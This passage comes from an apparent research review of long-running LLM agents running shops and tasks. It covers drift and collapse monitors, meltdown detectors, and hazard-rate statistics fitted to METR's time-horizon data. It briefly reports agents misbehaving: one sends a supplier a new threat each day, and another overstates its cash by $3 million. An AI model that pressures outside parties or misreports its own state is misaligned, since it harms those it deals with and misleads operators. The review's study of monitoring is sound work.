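An alarm tuned to one model can be useless on another. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen2.5-7B and moved it to Llama-3.1-8B, with the same tasks and tools, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and distinguished healthy from failing runs no better than chance. It did well after being recalibrated on healthy Llama runs. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found much the same in long dialogues. It tested two rules, tuned on GPT-4o mini, on Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B without retuning them. The cumulative-sum rule caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simple threshold caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues without drift. An operator who upgrades an agent's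 model should therefore expect to collect a new baseline.

A monitor cannot raise an alarm while it is still collecting its baseline. In the dialogue study, the monitor could not raise one before turn 40, six turns after the first scheduled change. In the online shops, two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, so a monitor that spent its first month collecting a baseline would have missed both.

### A stability index tested only in simulation

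Some proposed monitors track behaviour instead of profit. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures into an index from 0 to 1. The measures include how consistently an agent words its answers, which tools it picks and how often a human has to step in. The monitor raises an alarm when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

In Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, drift cut the rate of successful tasks from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative fall of 42%, and first became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Rath modelled how systems built on GPT-4 and Claude might behave rather than observing real agents, so the size and speed of the decline follow from the modelling assumptions. Parts of the paper refer to 18 months of observation, as though the data came from companies, but the methods section describes only simulated workflows.

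The index could still be useful, but its design makes it slow. If the windows do not overlap, the alarm needs at least 150 interactions, while the median workflow in the simulation had only 127. Averaging also hides a problem that affects only one measure. If an agent with an index of 0.94 suddenly began choosing tools in a completely different way, and nothing else changed, the index would fall only to about 0.86. Dubey avoids this by keeping a separate total for each group of signals and raising an alarm when any total passes the limit.

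### Drift that shows only in the totals

A monitor that reviews actions one by one can approve every step of a gradual decline. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported AI incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In 56 of them, behaviour drifted over repeated interaction away from the agent's intended role or from what the user wanted. In 43 of these, a person took part in every exchange, as with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting racist messages within 16 hours of its release. The other 13 involved agents working more independently.

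One of those 13 is the Claude agent that ran a newsroom's vending machine until the business went broke. The researchers place it among cases where "the divergence appeared in accumulated results rather than in any exchange". That description fits the freebies and odd purchases better than the moment when the agent set every price to zero. A reviewer could defend one free snack as good customer service, but not 40 in a week. An operator could catch this pattern by running a cumulative sum on the value of the goods an agent gives away. A rule against selling below cost would stop the zero prices at once.

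The 56 cases are weak evidence of how common drift is. The researchers warn that their counts describe only the documented record. They checked 280 of the incidents their search had left out and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed more than 200 overall. Slow losses are probably under-reported too, because news outlets cover a deleted database but usually not a shop that earns a little less each month.

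### Rules for sudden stops

The simplest alarm for collapse counts rare events. If a healthy shop has a 5% chance of selling nothing on any given day, the probability of three such days in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A year contains 363 overlapping three-day stretches, so an alarm triggered by three days in a row without sales would go off in only about 4% of years at a healthy shop. If the agent or the shop stops completely and sales end, the alarm goes off on the third day.

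Like the cumulative sum, the rule depends on the days being independent. If one day without sales raises the chance of another to 30%, three in a row have a probability of 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 1 in 222, and the rule triggers about once a year in a healthy shop. The rule is also very poor at detecting slow decline. If the chance of a day without sales doubled to 10%, it would take about three years on average to trigger.

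A more basic weakness of counting days without sales is that sales can continue after the agent has stopped working, until the stock runs out. An alarm based on sales would be late by however long the stock lasted. The cumulative sum on profit would have the same delay, because it would start to climb only when sales stopped. To catch a collapse quickly, the operator has to count the agent's actions, such as restocking, ordering or answering messages.

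The clock a monitor runs on also matters. The o3-mini agent that wrote its tool calls as ordinary sentences never advanced the simulated date, so an alarm that checked once per simulated day would have received no readings for about 1,300 messages. An alarm that sounds after 50 messages without a valid tool call would have caught the failure early. Dubey found that an equally crude check caught all seven runs that had silently given up, which the statistical monitors had missed. It tested whether the agent's last step was empty or an unfinished tool call.

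### A detector for meltdowns

Khanal and colleagues tried to detect meltdown from the pattern of tool use. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with 33 tasks for each combination of subject and length. Each model tried every task three times with a standard program and three times with one that kept a notebook. This produced 23,392 completed runs, which the paper calls episodes.

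The study gives partial credit for unfinished work. Each task has three to six weighted parts. In a task about a slow database query, for example, finding the cause earns 0.25, reducing the number of queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that does everything except pass the tests scores 0.80. The table shows average scores with the standard program, grouped by how long a person would need for the task.

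| Subject | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Software scores halved, while document scores hardly moved, probably because tasks that take a person the same time can need very different numbers of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. On the longer tasks, the notebook lowered the scores of six models and made little difference to the other four.

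The average partial-credit score fell on longer tasks mainly because more runs failed badly, rather than because agents got through steadily less of the work. On the longest tasks, the average score was 0.59 and 53% of runs earned full marks, so the failed runs averaged only about 0.13. Most runs either finished the job or achieved very little. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before completing the first part rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest.

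The meltdown detector looks at the last five tool calls and measures their variety as entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the five calls that used tool i. It flags a meltdown when H is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five calls earlier. Only a few mixtures are possible with five calls, so the threshold is easy to interpret:

| Five calls | Entropy in bits | Above the threshold? |
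|---|---|---|
| One tool five times | 0 | No |
| One tool three times, another twice | 0.97 | No |
| Two tools twice each, a third once | 1.52 | No |
| One tool twice, three others once | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

The detector flags any agent that uses at least four different tools in five calls after a less varied stretch. An agent stuck on one action scores zero, the lowest possible value, so the detector never flags it. The detector even misses the paper's own example of disorganised behaviour, an agent that calls read, write, read, search, read and write, because that sequence uses only three tools.

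A separate rule in the program partly covers this gap by ending a run when the agent makes the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps. An agent that repeats itself with small variations escapes both rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent its supplier a new threat every day, so its calls were never identical, and their variety was low. The repeat rule can also stop healthy agents, such as one that checks its inbox several times while waiting for a delivery. Also requiring identical results would not help, since an empty inbox looks the same each time. Combining the count with a deadline, such as the promised delivery date, would be better.

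### Meltdown or exploration?

On the longest tasks, the detector most often flagged the two models with the best partial-credit scores, DeepSeek V3 (19% of runs) and MiniMax M2.5 (13%). No other model exceeded 4% at any task length. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control, while weak models repeat shallow routines that never look disorganised. But in one of the spirals they describe, an agent calls the same tool repeatedly with slightly different arguments, which would lower the entropy rather than raise it.

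Ordinary competent work can set off the detector. After reading five files in a row, an agent might list a folder, open a file, edit it and run the tests, as a programmer would. Those four actions and the last file it read involve four different tools, so the detector would flag it. The detector also needs two full windows to compare, so a run of fewer than ten calls cannot trigger it. Weak models that give up early would look stable simply because their runs are short.

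Comparing flagged runs with failed ones does not show that the detector catches failures. On the longest tasks, it flagged no runs by Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4.5 Air, although Llama failed 92% of the time and GLM failed a third of the time. DeepSeek V3 failed in about 20% of its runs and was flagged in 19%, but the study does not report whether these were the same runs.

The thresholds have not been checked against real meltdowns either. Khanal and colleagues describe choosing them to match 50 hand-labelled runs, but report that the values they used came from 1,590 short runs. They leave the table of the detector's accuracy blank until the labelling is done. The minimum rise in entropy is set at zero, so any increase counts as a jump. Until someone reads a sample of the flagged runs, or shows that they fail more often than the same model's other runs on the same tasks, exploration explains the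 higher rates at least as well as meltdown. Khanal and colleagues recommend saving a flagged run's progress and continuing with a fresh context window rather than abandoning it.

### Comparing beliefs with facts

An agent's records often go wrong before its results do. In the tea shop, a daily stock count would have revealed on day 2 that the records didn't match the shelf, 20 days before the first failed order. A weekly count would have revealed it on day 8, 14 days before the failure.

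Counting everything every day may take too much work in a real storeroom. If the shop sold 12 products and someone counted one a day in rotation, they would reach the tea by day 13, nine days before the failure. Picking a product at random each day would be less reliable, with an 18% chance of missing the tea until it was too late.

In a simulation, or any business with good databases, a program can do this automatically. Each day it could ask the agent to state its cash, its stock and the orders it is waiting for, then compare the answers with the true figures. GPT-5.4, running the simulated lender, overstated its cash by $3 million in month 27. A check with a 5% tolerance would have raised an alarm then, seven months before the money nearly ran out and early enough for new funding to arrive.

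The warning can also be very short. In Song and Cai's puzzle experiments, the agent's picture of the puzzle failed a median of two steps before its first invalid move. In the vending simulation, the sub-agent exposed a false belief about a delivery the same morning. The length of the warning depends on how long the business can run on a false belief before something exposes it. Spare stock and cash lengthen that time but also hide the problem from anyone who watches only the results.

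Dubey provides the best test of such checks on real agents. A program used the tool results an agent had received to recalculate the total it reported. This check caught 60% of failures, and 96% when the program also confirmed that the agent had made every necessary call. It raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, although the true rate could still be as high as about 5% in a sample that size. On the same runs, the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. On 120 later runs, the combined checks caught 93% of failures with no false alarms.

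These checks compare the agent with its own sources, so they fail when a source is wrong. A program that compared the tea shop's records with its delivery notes would have found a match, because the notes were wrong too. Belief checks also miss an agent that knows the facts but uses them badly, as Claudius did with its overpriced Coke Zero.

When a check failed, Dubey returned the run to the last point at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. This repaired 45% of the failures, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again. The most effective message told the agent which check had failed without giving it the right values. An agent running a shop is harder to rewind, because the supplier has already received the order and the customers have paid.

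## What can short runs tell us about longer ones under each pattern?

Before leaving an agent in charge of a shop for a year, an operator may have only a few short trials to go on. If the agent declines slowly, it is hard to judge how the early trend will continue, while for sudden collapse, the strength of the evidence depends on the total time observed across the trials.

### Extending a slow decline

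Suppose a shop's daily profit falls from $20 to $18 in the first 30 days. If profit keeps falling by the same amount each day, it reaches zero on day 300. If it keeps falling by the same percentage, the shop still earns about $7 on day 300. If the total drop grows with the square of time, as it might when one problem makes another worse, profit reaches zero on day 95.

| Day | Same amount each day | Same percentage each day | Loss speeding up |
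|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 15 | $19.00 | $18.97 | $19.50 |
| 30 | $18.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| 60 | $16.00 | $16.20 | $12.00 |
| 90 | $14.00 | $14.58 | $2.00 |
| 300 | $0.00 | $6.97 | – |

During the trial, the first two curves never differ by more than 3 cents, so nobody could tell them apart using only those 30 days of data. Knowing why profit is falling helps more. If a fixed share of customers leaves each month, the percentage curve is a sensible guess. If unsold stock is piling up and storage costs are growing, the loss will probably speed up.

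Storage costs had this effect on the online shop that Qwen3.5-Plus ran into bankruptcy. Its cash fell from ¥38,429 on 22 January to ¥19,198 on 1 April. A straight line through those two figures reaches zero around 9 June, about 69 days after the second one, and a constant percentage decline would still leave about ¥9,600 on that date. The balance actually went negative on 2 May, after only 31 days.

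Real profits also vary from day to day, which can hide the trend. With a standard deviation of $10 a day, a line fitted to 30 days of profit would show a decline of $2 over the month, give or take about $6. The trend would stand out from the noise only after about 100 days. A single run would have to last more than a year to show whether the decline was straight or curved.

### Runs that have not collapsed

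Now suppose an agent has run a shop for 365 days in each of five trials and has never collapsed. If the daily chance of collapse is p, the chance of getting through all 1,825 days is (1 − p)¹⁸²⁵. This equals 5% when p is about 0.16%. At any higher rate, such a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty, so 0.16% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. An agent with that daily rate has a 45% chance of collapsing within a year. (A quick way to get the limit is to divide 3 by the number of days observed.)

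The online-shop simulation tested each model in five year-long runs. For the 14 models that never went bankrupt, the results are therefore still compatible with a yearly bankruptcy risk as high as 45%. To bring that upper limit down to 10%, a model would need 29 year-long runs without a bankruptcy. It would need 59 for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%.

The daily figure assumes a constant hazard, so 61 trials of 30 days provide as much evidence as five trials of a year. Under this assumption, a run's good record suggests that the daily rate is low, but it doesn't make that run any safer than a new one.

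If the hazard of collapse rises with an agent's age, short trials can be badly misleading. The table gives the upper limit on the chance of collapse within a year when no trial has collapsed.

| Hazard as the run gets older | Five trials of 365 days | 61 trials of 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by about 30% each time the age doubles | 45% | 16% |
| Stays constant | 45% | 45% |
| Doubles each time the age doubles | 45% | 99.9% |

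The year-long trials give 45% in every row because they covered the whole year and so need no assumption about the hazard. If the hazard rises, 61 clean months are compatible with almost certain collapse within the year. The danger may also come from the agent's surroundings rather than its age. For example, a three-year trial of the simulated lender would have ended before the downturn, when most of its failures occurred.

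### Ord's half-life

Few researchers have enough year-long runs to measure a hazard, so some have looked for it in METR's curves, which plot an agent's success on software tasks against the time people need to do them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve passes 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent breaks down after two hours, and the agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

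Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need. This is the geometric law of *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* with human minutes in place of steps. If h is the 50% horizon,

chance of success on a task of length t = (1/2)^(t/h),

so h is the agent's half-life. Three tasks in a row that each have an 80% chance of success have a combined chance of 0.8³, or 51%. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon (0.32, to be exact). METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

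The proposal explains why an agent that can do one day's work may fail at two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing the first day, it has a 25% chance of completing both. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

Ord also pointed out that human results did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. People might be better than agents at fixing their mistakes. Or the data might mix people of different ability, each with a constant hazard. The average of their success curves would fall more slowly on long tasks than a single constant-hazard curve. In a footnote, Ord warned that mixing easy and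 hard tasks could distort the agents' curves in the same way.

### The revision

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying lifetimes:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if k is 1, which gives Ord's curve. It falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. He concluded that agents do not accumulate errors and that their risk of failure falls as they get further into a task.

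Ord had earlier proposed that agents have a half-life, but in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that they probably don't, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. Agents should therefore do better than his earlier proposal predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

The choice of curve matters most far from the 50% point. The table compares three curves for a hypothetical agent with a two-hour horizon. The third is the log-logistic curve, which METR uses, where the probability of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

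| Prediction | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80% success | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 104 seconds | 6 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 6% | 20% | 25% |

The data can't show which of the last two curves is right. Hamilton compared them on 14 language models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. At high reliability, the curves differ even more in his fits than in this example, and Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the log-logistic one. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. The same arithmetic gives the 299 clean runs needed to show a 1% yearly risk. Results on *Project Euler*, a collection of mathematical programming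 problems, are similar. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that exponential and logistic curves produced comparable horizons, and describes the results as summaries of a benchmark, not measurements of a mechanism.

Results on very short tasks can also distort the estimate for long ones. In a separate note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the best-fitting curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

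### One curve, several hazards

Zhao argues that Hamilton and Ord read too much into the curve, whichever formula fits best, because tasks that take people the same time are not equally hard for an agent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao's model gives each task its own difficulty, Z, so that

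chance of success = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k).

In this formula, k describes the hazard within a single task. METR's fitted curve averages over all values of Z. Because the long tasks that succeed are mostly easy ones, mixing tasks can make a constant or rising hazard appear to fall, but it can't make a falling hazard appear constant or rising.

The curve therefore sets only a lower limit on k. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β could have come from any k of β or more, given a suitable spread of difficulties. With β = 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2). The three curves would be identical at every length, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. The same holds for Hamilton's estimates. If the fitted value is 0.6, the true k is at least 0.6, and the hazard could still be falling, constant or rising.

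### What repeated runs add

Running an agent twice on the same task gives information that the curve lacks. Suppose the two attempts are independent apart from sharing the task's difficulty. The chance that both succeed is then exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k), the square of the single-run chance. This is also the chance of succeeding once on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, two attempts at a one-hour task are as risky as one attempt at a two-hour task. With a rising hazard, doubling a task's length more than doubles the risk, so two attempts are as risky as one attempt at a task less than twice as long.

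For an agent with a two-hour horizon and β = 0.8, the possibilities look like this:

| Hazard within a task | One attempt succeeds at two hours | Both attempts succeed at two hours | Length at which both succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% | 50 minutes |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% | 60 minutes |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43% | 85 minutes |

Agreement between attempts at the same task suggests a rising hazard. When success drops steeply with task length, most tasks are either well within the agent's reach or well beyond it, so two attempts usually end the same way.

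*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that in METR's data, an agent's attempts at the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases. If every attempt had been an independent draw from the curve, the figure would have been about 60%. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which four attempts all succeed half the time was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. In Zhao's model, a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

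### Zhao's results and their assumptions

Zhao estimated 1/k for each language model in two public releases of METR's runs, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. A 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1 would be good evidence that hazards fall within tasks. No model had such an interval in any of the main analyses, so the data contain no good evidence of this, though hazards may still fall.

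For the most capable models (horizons of at least 100 minutes), many intervals for 1/k lay entirely below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. Comparing GPT-5's attempts from different batches in the older release gave a 1/k of 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54), or a k of about 3.3. The table counts the capable models whose interval indicated a rising hazard.

| Attempts compared | Older release | Newer release |
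|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs launched in different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, but only on tasks that people had been timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row compares attempts from different batches to guard against shared faults. If a server problem spoils several attempts launched together, they fail together, and the hazard appears to rise when it doesn't. Comparing different batches removes this problem but not every kind of correlation. For one model in the newer release, a remaining correlation of 0.26 would be enough to make the results consistent with a constant hazard, while other models would need up to 0.65. The two releases share 155 tasks, so neither independently confirms the other.

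The last row shows how much depends on the human times. In the newer release, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. These times have also complicated other analyses. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the statistician Jonas Moss allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, and estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own similar model gave longer 80% horizons than METR's for recent models. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated times as real differences in difficulty.

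Zhao also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, that METR's decisions to rerun or drop attempts were unrelated to the attempts' results, and that the log-logistic curve is the right shape. He notes that none of these assumptions can be verified from the data.

Reading k as a hazard that changes during a task also assumes that an eight-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that continues for another six. Nobody can check this with METR's data, because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. If eight-hour tasks are simply a harder kind of work, a k above 1 means that difficulty grows faster than human time, and the agent may be no more likely to fail late in a task than early. Nguyen and Fithian's results make this a serious possibility. They found that difficulty for AI agents hardly changed between tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes, then rose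 steeply with length.

### Longer runs, more runs, or the same task at several lengths

An operator needs longer runs to measure a slow decline. With the noisy profits above, ten runs of 30 days would estimate the average daily change to within about 7 cents, which is as large as the decline. One run of 300 days would estimate it to within 0.7 cents with the same number of simulated days. The operator still needs a few such runs, because one shop's decline may not be typical.

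If sudden collapse has a constant hazard, more runs are as informative as longer ones, and an operator can do them in parallel. Sixty-one agents can produce five years of experience in a month, which matters for a real shop, where a test can't go faster than real time. Some runs should still last as long as the planned deployment, in case the hazard rises over time.

To find out whether the hazard rises, researchers need to run the same task at several lengths, with repeated attempts at each. Suppose an agent completes the first half of a task 80% of the time. If the hazard is constant, both halves are equally risky, and the agent should complete the whole task 64% of the time. If the hazard rises with k = 2, the figure is 41%, and if it falls with k = 0.5, the figure is 73%. For a single task, reliably telling 64% from 41% takes about 100 attempts at each length, whereas METR normally launches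 six attempts per task. Zhao suggests combining this design with deliberately inserted errors, which would help show whether an agent fails because the task was always hard or because its own mistakes misled it.

Simulated shops make part of this easier, since a year-long run includes the first 30 and 90 days and its records show when the shop failed. But a shop that fails on day 250 may do so because of its stock and debts or because of the agent's accumulated history. To separate the two, researchers could save the shop's state on day 200 and continue from there many times, half with the original agent and half with a new agent that receives only the accounts. If the original agent collapsed more often, its history would be the likely cause.
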